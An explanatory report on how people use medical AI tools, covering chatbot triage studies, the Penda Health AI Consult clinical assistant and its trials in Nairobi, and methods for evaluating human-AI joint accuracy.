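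The simulation reproduced some of the loss in naming conditions, but the simulated patients still did far better than people. It also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results were unrelated. For choosing an action, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only two or three points higher. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one, whereas people given the same scenario varied.

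One likely reason is that language models describe problems more fully than people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and human users on tasks outside medicine. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and simulated users gave more specific information. The paper concludes that such simulators create an "easy mode" for the systems they test. GPT-4o may also have recognized which symptoms mattered, regardless of its instructions about medical knowledge.

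### Older models and acted symptoms

The participants used their chatbots between August and October 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since retired the model in the trial, and that its newer models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. No one appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. A trial registration on the website Syfrah describes a similar comparison, in which members of the public use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses.

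Better medical knowledge alone would not have prevented most of the drop in naming relevant conditions, because the 2024 models already named one 95% of the time. Newer models would need to get more information from users and make the best answer easier to recognise. Asking more questions may well draw out more information, but that has to be tested with people.

It is also unclear how acting as a patient affected the results. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Participants could report only what was in the text, so they couldn't add details that a real patient could, such as exactly where it hurts. But they had every relevant fact in writing. A real patient may have forgotten one or never noticed it, and may be in pain or frightened.

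The trial is strong evidence that people fail to receive a correct diagnosis from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they fail to receive correct advice about where to go. This is its most important limit, because knowing what to do matters more than knowing the name of the condition. Someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will probably still get treatment. The models alone were wrong about what to do in about 44% of cases, so users who followed them perfectly would still have made many mistakes. When people used the models through conversation, accuracy was at least 12 percentage points lower on average, but for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance.

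Newer models may give better advice of this kind. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the doctors' level of urgency in 77.3% of its responses to questions about breathing problems and understated the urgency in 4.7%. Those questions differ from the Oxford scenarios, so the 77.3% is not directly comparable with the earlier models' 56.3%. If the improvement is general, chatbots now give correct advice more often, and there are more cases in which users could miss it.

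### Chats that ask first

Bean thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write a perfect description. Symptom checkers such as Ada already do this. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people judged how urgently a case needed care, then used either Ada or ChatGPT and judged it again. Ada's users improved from 53.2% to 64.5% correct, while ChatGPT's users went from 54.8% to 54.2%.

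Ada's advantage came mainly from cases that needed no doctor. Its users recognised 13.1% of these at first and 36.9% afterwards, while the share among ChatGPT's users fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. The two products differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the questions alone.

Even Ada's users often failed to benefit from correct advice. In 170 cases the user was wrong at first and Ada was right, but the user switched to the right answer in only 63 (37%). This underreliance resembles the Oxford participants' failure to repeat correct suggestions. Ada still helped overall because it was wrong in only 29 cases where the user was right at first. Users kept their correct answer in 21 of those.

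In a much larger experiment, reported in *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to consult one of five versions of a chatbot about their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, with either standard medical questions or questions the model chose.

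The researchers counted a chatbot's answer as correct if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant later reported getting from a doctor or other health professional. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 1,228 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly.

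These results suggest that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out, even when the symptoms are real. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. Users who see five possible diagnoses still have to choose among them, and the Oxford participants did little better than chance at that kind of choice.

Users also have to notice the chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that asks for missing details. When an early version asked questions before giving any answer, all ten participants answered at least some of them. A later version put the questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some had not seen them, and another took them as "rhetorical questions to consider".

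The researchers then moved the answer to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. In a test, 130 people asked about their own health. They found this version more helpful and more relevant to their situation than an ordinary chatbot, and they often answered its questions. They were neutral about which of the two they would use next time. The test measured satisfaction, so it does not show whether anyone reached a better conclusion. The two chatbots also differed in training as well as layout.

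### ChatGPT Health and complete descriptions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice feature for the public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, without involving users. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

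ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The output itself was wrong, at least by the standard of the three doctors who set the correct answers, since nobody had left out a symptom or misread the advice. In one asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then wrote that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Better presentation would not have fixed that recommendation, although a reader who knew what the sign meant might have rejected it.

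The researchers also found that a warning in the test was unreliable. A banner with a link to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to one description of a patient with suicidal thoughts. When they added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none of the responses.

The 52% figure covers a narrow set of emergencies. The 64 responses came from four descriptions, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. It did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. On the same descriptions, OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, underestimated only 12.5% of emergencies (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe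 side in a structured test*). Both products recommended too much care for about two-thirds of the patients who could have stayed at home.

The answer format also affects the error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the four emergencies to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a message like one a patient might write, and asked for either a letter from A to D or an ordinary reply. The table shows how often the models recommended less than immediate emergency care.

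| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| **Patient's wording** | 20.8% | 50.0% |

When the models were given the patient's wording in prose, every error was advice to get care soon, which counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the replies considered same-day care appropriate for the patient with asthma symptoms, which contradicts the Mount Sinai doctors' standard. These results show that a large part of a measured error rate can depend on how researchers turn a conditional reply into a single level of urgency. They do not show that ChatGPT Health's advice was safe, because it was not one of the six models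 tested.

A patient also has to turn advice into action. To follow the advice about ketoacidosis, she must take the readings while ill, know which values are high and understand that having no meter is a reason to go to hospital. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. Even if a doctor rates a reply as safe, these adults may still be unsure whether to go to hospital after reading it.

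## One clinical assistant in Nairobi, redesigned and then put to a trial

AI Consult advises clinicians instead of patients. It reads the notes clinicians type into the medical record, so they don't have to describe the case separately. It runs at Penda Health, a private network of 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda introduced the assistant in February 2024, changed how its advice reached clinicians in January 2025, and then took part in two large studies of the new version.

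### Version 1: a button and a menu

In version 1, a clinician who wanted advice pressed a button in the patient's record and chose from a menu, which eventually had four options (detailed comments on the case, a short summary, a treatment plan, or feedback on the notes). OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a reply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the assistant in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures from the system's logs, with 4% of visits at first, 47% after eight months and 21.7% overall. Those logs end on 1 October 2024, so the 60% may refer to later months.

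Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they often skipped the assistant when a case looked familiar. This is a basic weakness of advice on request, because a clinician who doesn't suspect a mistake won't ask for help. Slow internet connections and suggestions of drugs unavailable in Kenya also discouraged use.

Even clinicians who asked for advice often left their notes unchanged after receiving it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the assistant's detailed comments. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians changed nothing in their notes in 62%. In 362 visits, the clinician kept a plan that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, despite helpful advice from the assistant.

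The reviewers also judged 115 replies (7.8%) to be harmful. By the paper's calculation, clinicians followed 67 of these (58%) at least partly, but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice without changing anything, whereas following a correction takes work, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians found bad advice more convincing.

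Penda's own audit of 100 random cases had found no harmful replies among the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of all replies were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of that size would be about 1 in 3,000. So the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the detailed comments were riskier than the shorter replies.

### Version 2: when to give advice

Version 2 has no button. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

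- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can still keep her original plan after any alert. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

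Penda first considered having the assistant check the notes and give advice when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then she had often explained the plan to the patient and would find it awkward to change. Checking much earlier would have meant commenting on unfinished notes. As a compromise, Penda had the assistant check the notes as the clinician left each field.

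The reply also had to arrive quickly, so Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that might have given better answers to hard questions. During the first month of live use, so many clinicians sent notes at once that replies slowed, and engineers reworked the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Faster replies did not help clinicians who wrote up their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

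The triggers also caused a loop of pop-ups. A clinician might be halfway through her notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. To acknowledge it, she had to click outside the box she was typing in, which the software treated as a sign that she had finished. It then sent the notes to the model, which could produce another red alert, often clinically inappropriate because the notes were incomplete. Engineers found the problem in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

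### Thresholds and the green tick

Penda's written instructions to the model use definitions and examples to set the threshold for each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered those alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer histories than Penda's clinicians normally took, so Penda relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that alerts also appeared when a child's blood pressure was missing, although Penda doesn't routinely measure it in children. A medically sound alert can still add to alert fatigue if it flags the absence of a measurement the clinic doesn't routinely take.

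The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for useful advice that did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting when nothing appeared, unable to tell whether the software had found no problem or was still checking.

The green tick may, however, give too much reassurance. When physicians later rated a sample of visits, they found treatment errors in 33.6% of those whose final treatment check was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

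### What an extra step costs

Korom and colleagues say clinicians made limited use of version 1 because they had to interrupt a visit and ask for advice. They also cite earlier research in which clinicians followed advice more often when it appeared automatically. But Penda did not test the two versions side by side, and it changed the model's instructions, the length of the replies and the staff coaching as well as the interface. The history of AI Consult therefore can't show how much the button or the menu mattered.

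No experiment appears to have varied only the number of clicks or menu levels between a clinician and correct AI advice. The Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk alerts comes close. Clinicians acted far less often when they had to open the alert themselves than when it appeared automatically, but the automatic alert also interrupted their work, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the effort needed to open it.

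Inconvenience can also make it hard to find out whether a tool works. StatsChat (2026) discusses a randomised trial of an AI stethoscope that clinicians used less and less, citing workflow barriers. Detection of heart failure was 2.33 times as high among patients examined with the device as among similar patients in the control group. But that comparison leaves out patients whose clinicians did not use the stethoscope, so it depends on how well the researchers matched patients rather than on randomisation.

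### The 2025 study with OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues say Penda chose these clinicians at random. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, which Penda treated as a period for learning and repairs, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

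These figures imply a high error rate without the tool. One error in 18 visits is 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. The same calculation for treatment gives about 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that the unusually high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance.

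Another difficulty is that the physicians judged the care from the notes, and fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). They also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0), which may have been part of how the tool helped.

Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians and helped analyse the results. The physicians did not know which group they were rating, which protected the ratings from favouritism but not the choice of what to measure. Among the patients whom Penda reached by phone eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

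### Red pop-ups that changed little at first

Penda tracked how often the final check in a visit was still red, meaning that the model still flagged a problem. At the start, this happened in 35–40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who received red pop-ups were resolving hardly more problems than clinicians who couldn't see their alerts.

Penda fixed alerts that had not appeared reliably. It also asked respected colleagues at each clinic to explain the tool, and told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked among their peers. Many were surprised by their rank. The share of visits left in red then fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7%. Because the fixes and the coaching overlapped, the study can't separate their effects.

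The measure is also weak because the same model that raises an alert decides whether the clinician has dealt with it. A clinician who wanted a better rank could learn to write notes that turned the alert off. The physicians' ratings improved too, which suggests that such notes don't fully explain the improvement, but those ratings also depended on the notes.

The most serious failure came in the first month, when an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a clinic visit. During the visit, AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Penda's review concluded that following this advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts were not reliably visible then and the system did not yet record acknowledgements. In the group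 without the tool, a young adult with chest pain also died after the software, running silently, had flagged the need for closer examination of the heart and lungs.

### The randomised trial

A more independent test began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

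Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2 and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients, and physicians who did not know a patient's group decided whether each event counted as treatment failure.

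Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the tool. The result probably reversed because the researchers randomised clinicians, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the unadjusted ratio would make the tool look worse than it was.

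A made-up example with two clinics produces much the same pattern:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A** | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| **Clinic B** | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Failures were less common with the tool at each clinic but more common overall, because two-thirds of the patients in the tool group went to the clinic where failures were frequent. The trial's adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it is the better estimate of the tool's effect.

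Agweyu and colleagues do not report failures for each clinic or explain the reversal, so this account is an inference. A few busy clinicians with high failure rates could have had the same effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so they are weaker support than 14 independent results would be.

Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", although the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the control group had also probably learned from version 1, which had been available throughout Penda's clinics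 in 2024, and this may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

### Better notes and similar treatment

Physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as an improvement in decisions, but version 2 let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

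More direct measures of care showed little change. The researchers found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, in prescribing malaria drugs, or in diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small, and the one for antibiotics covered only 315 patients with a fever. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

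### Why clinicians did not follow correct alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 195. Even if the reviewers considered all 195 of those responses unjustified, they must have thought the same of at least 521 of the other 805 (65%). By contrast, most overrides of drug interaction warnings in intensive care seemed appropriate.

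Clinicians no longer had to ask for advice in version 2, as they had in version 1, but correct advice still often didn't have its full effect. An acknowledgement shows only that a clinician closed the pop-up, as the doctor and the pharmacist did in San Francisco, not that she read it. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas clinicians had received coaching when unresolved alerts fell a few weeks earlier. Inattention or lack of trust is therefore a plausible part of the explanation.

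But a clinician may also have understood an alert, agreed with it and been unable to act. Patients paid cash for about 44% of the visits in the 2025 study, and a patient may refuse a test she can't afford. The recommended drug may be out of stock. Clinicians who used version 2 asked Penda to update it with locally available drugs, so its advice did not always fit what they could offer.

Patients may also want something other than what the alert recommends. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest patients were more satisfied when given the medicines they felt they needed. If a clinician follows a correct alert and withholds an antibiotic, the patient may go to a pharmacy that will sell it.

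Sometimes the alert may not have fit the case. One clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the advice helpful about half the time, and that the rest was seldom wrong. Safe and appropriate advice can still add nothing to a clinician's existing plan.

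The trial did not report why clinicians left alerts in red, so it can't show how much a better interface would help. Penda could ask a clinician who leaves an alert in red to choose between "not in stock", "patient declined" and "I disagree". The choice would have to be quick and the options specific, or the answers could become as uninformative as the pharmacists' "Clinician Reviewed". If most answers were "not in stock", Penda could give the model the clinic's stock list so that it suggested drugs the patient could get. Changing the display would not help if a patient declined a test because of its price.

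It is also unclear how much harm the ignored alerts caused. Only six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, too few to detect a modest effect on either outcome. The researchers excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a missed alert could be especially dangerous. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses get better without the ideal treatment. A clinician could therefore ignore many correct alerts without seeing any harm, and have little reason to expect the next one to matter as much as the infant's.

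## How to test a person and a model together

The researchers in the Nairobi trial recorded both the alerts and the clinicians' responses, so they could show that clinicians left correct alerts unresolved. Most tests of AI models record only the output. This is usually true of alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A tester sends the model prompts and grades the replies. Some researchers argue that alignment evaluation should also measure what people do with those replies.

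### Why testing the model alone is not enough

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides safety evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation examines the model and its outputs, human interaction evaluation examines people using it, and systemic impact evaluation examines effects on society, the economy and the environment. For false information, a capability test would measure how often the model makes factual errors. An interaction test would measure whether readers believe those errors, and a systemic study might test for changes in public trust in the media.

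The argument for testing a person and a model together comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each component of a system separately and treat the combined results as a test of the whole. This misses harm that arises when working components and people interact. In the San Francisco overdose, the robot and the bar-code scanner would each have passed a test of its own function.

Weidinger and her co-authors collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that studied people. The gap persists in some fields. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that carries out tasks with some independence, included 13 reports, only two of which tested the AI in nurses' live work.

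A human interaction evaluation measures what people do with a model as well as what the model outputs. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a static test, in which people may write the prompts or grade the replies but are not studied themselves. A static test can overstate a risk, because a model that produces falsehoods does little harm if users notice and reject them. It can also miss harms that develop through interaction, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot whose individual replies all seem harmless. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds that tests of single replies may not predict how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

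### DECAI, a model of the interface

Testers also need to decide which parts of an interface to examine. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) proposes a method called DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems). It borrows from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. In home heating, a thermostat controls a heater, and a sensor sends the room's temperature back to the thermostat. In DECAI, the AI corresponds to the thermostat and the user to the room. The interface corresponds to both the heater and the sensor, because it presents the AI's output to the user and passes the user's response back to the AI.

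Two relationships describe this:

what the user receives = the AI's output, as changed by the display

what the AI receives = the user's response, as changed by the controls

The AI's next output then depends on what it received, so a distortion in either direction can grow over time.

Each feature of the interface also pushes the user towards or away from an action. DECAI ranks these pushes from "demand" through "encourage", "request", "allow" and "discourage" to "refuse". Penda's first version "allowed" clinicians to ask for advice, and the red pop-ups in its second "demanded" an acknowledgement. Penda's loop of pop-ups was a fault in how the interface collected input, and grading GPT-4o's advice on complete notes would not have revealed it.

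An evaluator using DECAI works through five questions:

1. What are the user's skills, state of mind and surroundings?
2. Which features present the output and collect the input, and what do they push the user to do?
3. How does this affect the user?
4. How does the effect change with repeated use?
5. How often does the system update?

The paper applies these questions to TikTok, where users must open the share menu or hold a finger on the screen to find the "not interested" button. It suggests that young users may not find the button, and that the app may then treat their continued watching as interest and show them more of the same harmful material. The paper does not test this hypothesis. DECAI helps evaluators choose what to test, but only an experiment can show whether moving the button would make a difference.

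### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

A simple formula connects a model's accuracy with the accuracy of the decisions people make with its help:

joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the model's accuracy, a is the chance that the final decision is right when the model is right, and b is that chance when the model is wrong. Underreliance lowers a, and overreliance lowers b. Compare two products:

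| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's accuracy (p)** | 95% | 85% |
| **Final decision right when the model is right (a)** | 60% | 90% |
| **Final decision right when the model is wrong (b)** | 20% | 40% |
| **Joint accuracy** | 58% | 82.5% |

Users of product 1 make the right decision 58% of the time (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.57 + 0.01 = 0.58), and users of product 2 do so 82.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.765 + 0.06 = 0.825). A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy would choose product 1.

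The formula also shows where improvement helps most. If a and b stay the same, raising the accuracy of product 1's model by one percentage point raises joint accuracy by a − b, or 0.4 points. Raising a by one point raises joint accuracy by 0.95 points. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) applies similar reasoning to training. It models a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone, and trains the AI to maximise the expected value of the final decisions, taking into account the effort of checking. The most accurate AI did not always give the best result.

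Neither product in the table does as well as its own model would alone. In 100 cases, product 2's users correct 6 of the model's 15 errors but get 8.5 of the 85 cases wrong that the model had right. A person improves on the model only if the errors corrected outnumber the right answers lost:

(1 − p) × b > p × (1 − a)

If a model is 95% accurate, a person who corrected all its errors would still have to get about 94.7% of the other cases right to match it. As models improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to keep a person in charge, though there may be legal or ethical reasons to do so.

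Joint accuracy can also rise without showing how users' behavior changed. Suppose a new display leads product 2's users to accept every answer. Then a rises to 100%, b falls to zero, and joint accuracy rises from 82.5% to 85%, although nobody catches errors any more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that a gain in team accuracy can come from accepting more correct advice or from telling right and wrong advice apart. It describes a method that separately counts how often people follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override wrong advice and override right advice.

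Counting how often people follow the model is even less informative. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user overrides 20 of its answers. All 100 final answers are right if those 20 were the model's errors, but only 60 are right if the model had answered all 20 correctly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the range of possible final accuracy is widest when people follow the AI at a rate equal to its accuracy, which might otherwise look like ideal behaviour.

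The formula counts every mistake equally, although sending a patient with a brain bleed to bed is far worse than sending a patient with a cold to a doctor. It also makes no distinction between ignoring an AI that was only slightly more likely to be right than the user and ignoring one that was far more likely to be right, which is a much bigger mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises simple right-or-wrong measures of reliance for this second reason.

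With a chatbot, p also depends on the user. For naming conditions in the Oxford trial, the right p is the 69% that the chatbots achieved in conversation with participants, not the 95% they achieved when given the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, which is half of 69%. So even if every correct answer came from a chatbot, participants used at most half of the chatbots' correct suggestions.

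### What each design can show

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | The model's accuracy on prepared cases | Whether anyone receives or uses the answer |
| **Person alone** | What people achieve without the model | The model's effect |
| **Person and model together** | Joint accuracy, a and b | Which part of the interface caused a loss |
| **Same output, different displays** | The display's effect | Whether the effect lasts in daily work |
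| **Deliberately wrong outputs** | How well people catch errors | How often such errors occur in practice |
| **Field trial** | What happens to real patients or customers | Often, why it happened |

The first three designs are most useful when one study uses all three on the same cases. A tester needs results for the person alone to tell whether a user who reached the right answer needed the model, and results for the model alone to tell whether its correct answers were lost when people used it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study of this kind in which programmers would fix real faults in open-source software. It would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people working with AI in turns. It would record the number of faults fixed, how often programmers were right to accept or override a suggestion,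 and how well they solved other problems without AI before and after.

Tests of a person and a model together need to measure performance, because users can misjudge it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the non-profit METR found that software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had finished 20% faster.

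Tests need deliberately wrong outputs because accurate models make few errors to study. If a model is 95% accurate, a tester needs about 2,000 ordinary decisions to see how people handle 100 errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers created the errors themselves. Physicians examined a mannequin and the data of six simulated sepsis patients, while an experimenter played the nurse. They received safe or unsafe AI recommendations and had to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. This design should be used only in a simulator, because it would be unethical to deliberately give doctors unsafe advice about real patients.

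A tester can measure a and b in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, and then calculate joint accuracy with the model's real p. But participants who see that many errors will probably become suspicious. They may catch more errors and reject more correct advice than they would in practice, much as Manzey's students ignored most alarms when few were true. An experiment with fewer wrong cases is more realistic but needs more participants.

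### Good and bad predictions at Ohio State

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses responded to AI predictions of varying quality. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

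Participants separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. A 100% loss would remove the gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that they worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

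Participants had done well without AI on some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths. But participants lost this advantage when they saw the algorithm's wrong predictions. The researchers concluded that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that lack of effort did not explain the results.

Adding the highlighted data to the prediction made no significant difference. Even when the data did not support a wrong prediction, participants followed the solid red bar that showed the prediction. This is some evidence that a Patriot crew would not have caught the false missile even if the display had shown its speed next to the symbol. Contrary evidence may need to be at least as prominent as the conclusion, or to appear before it, though the Ohio State experiment did not test either change.

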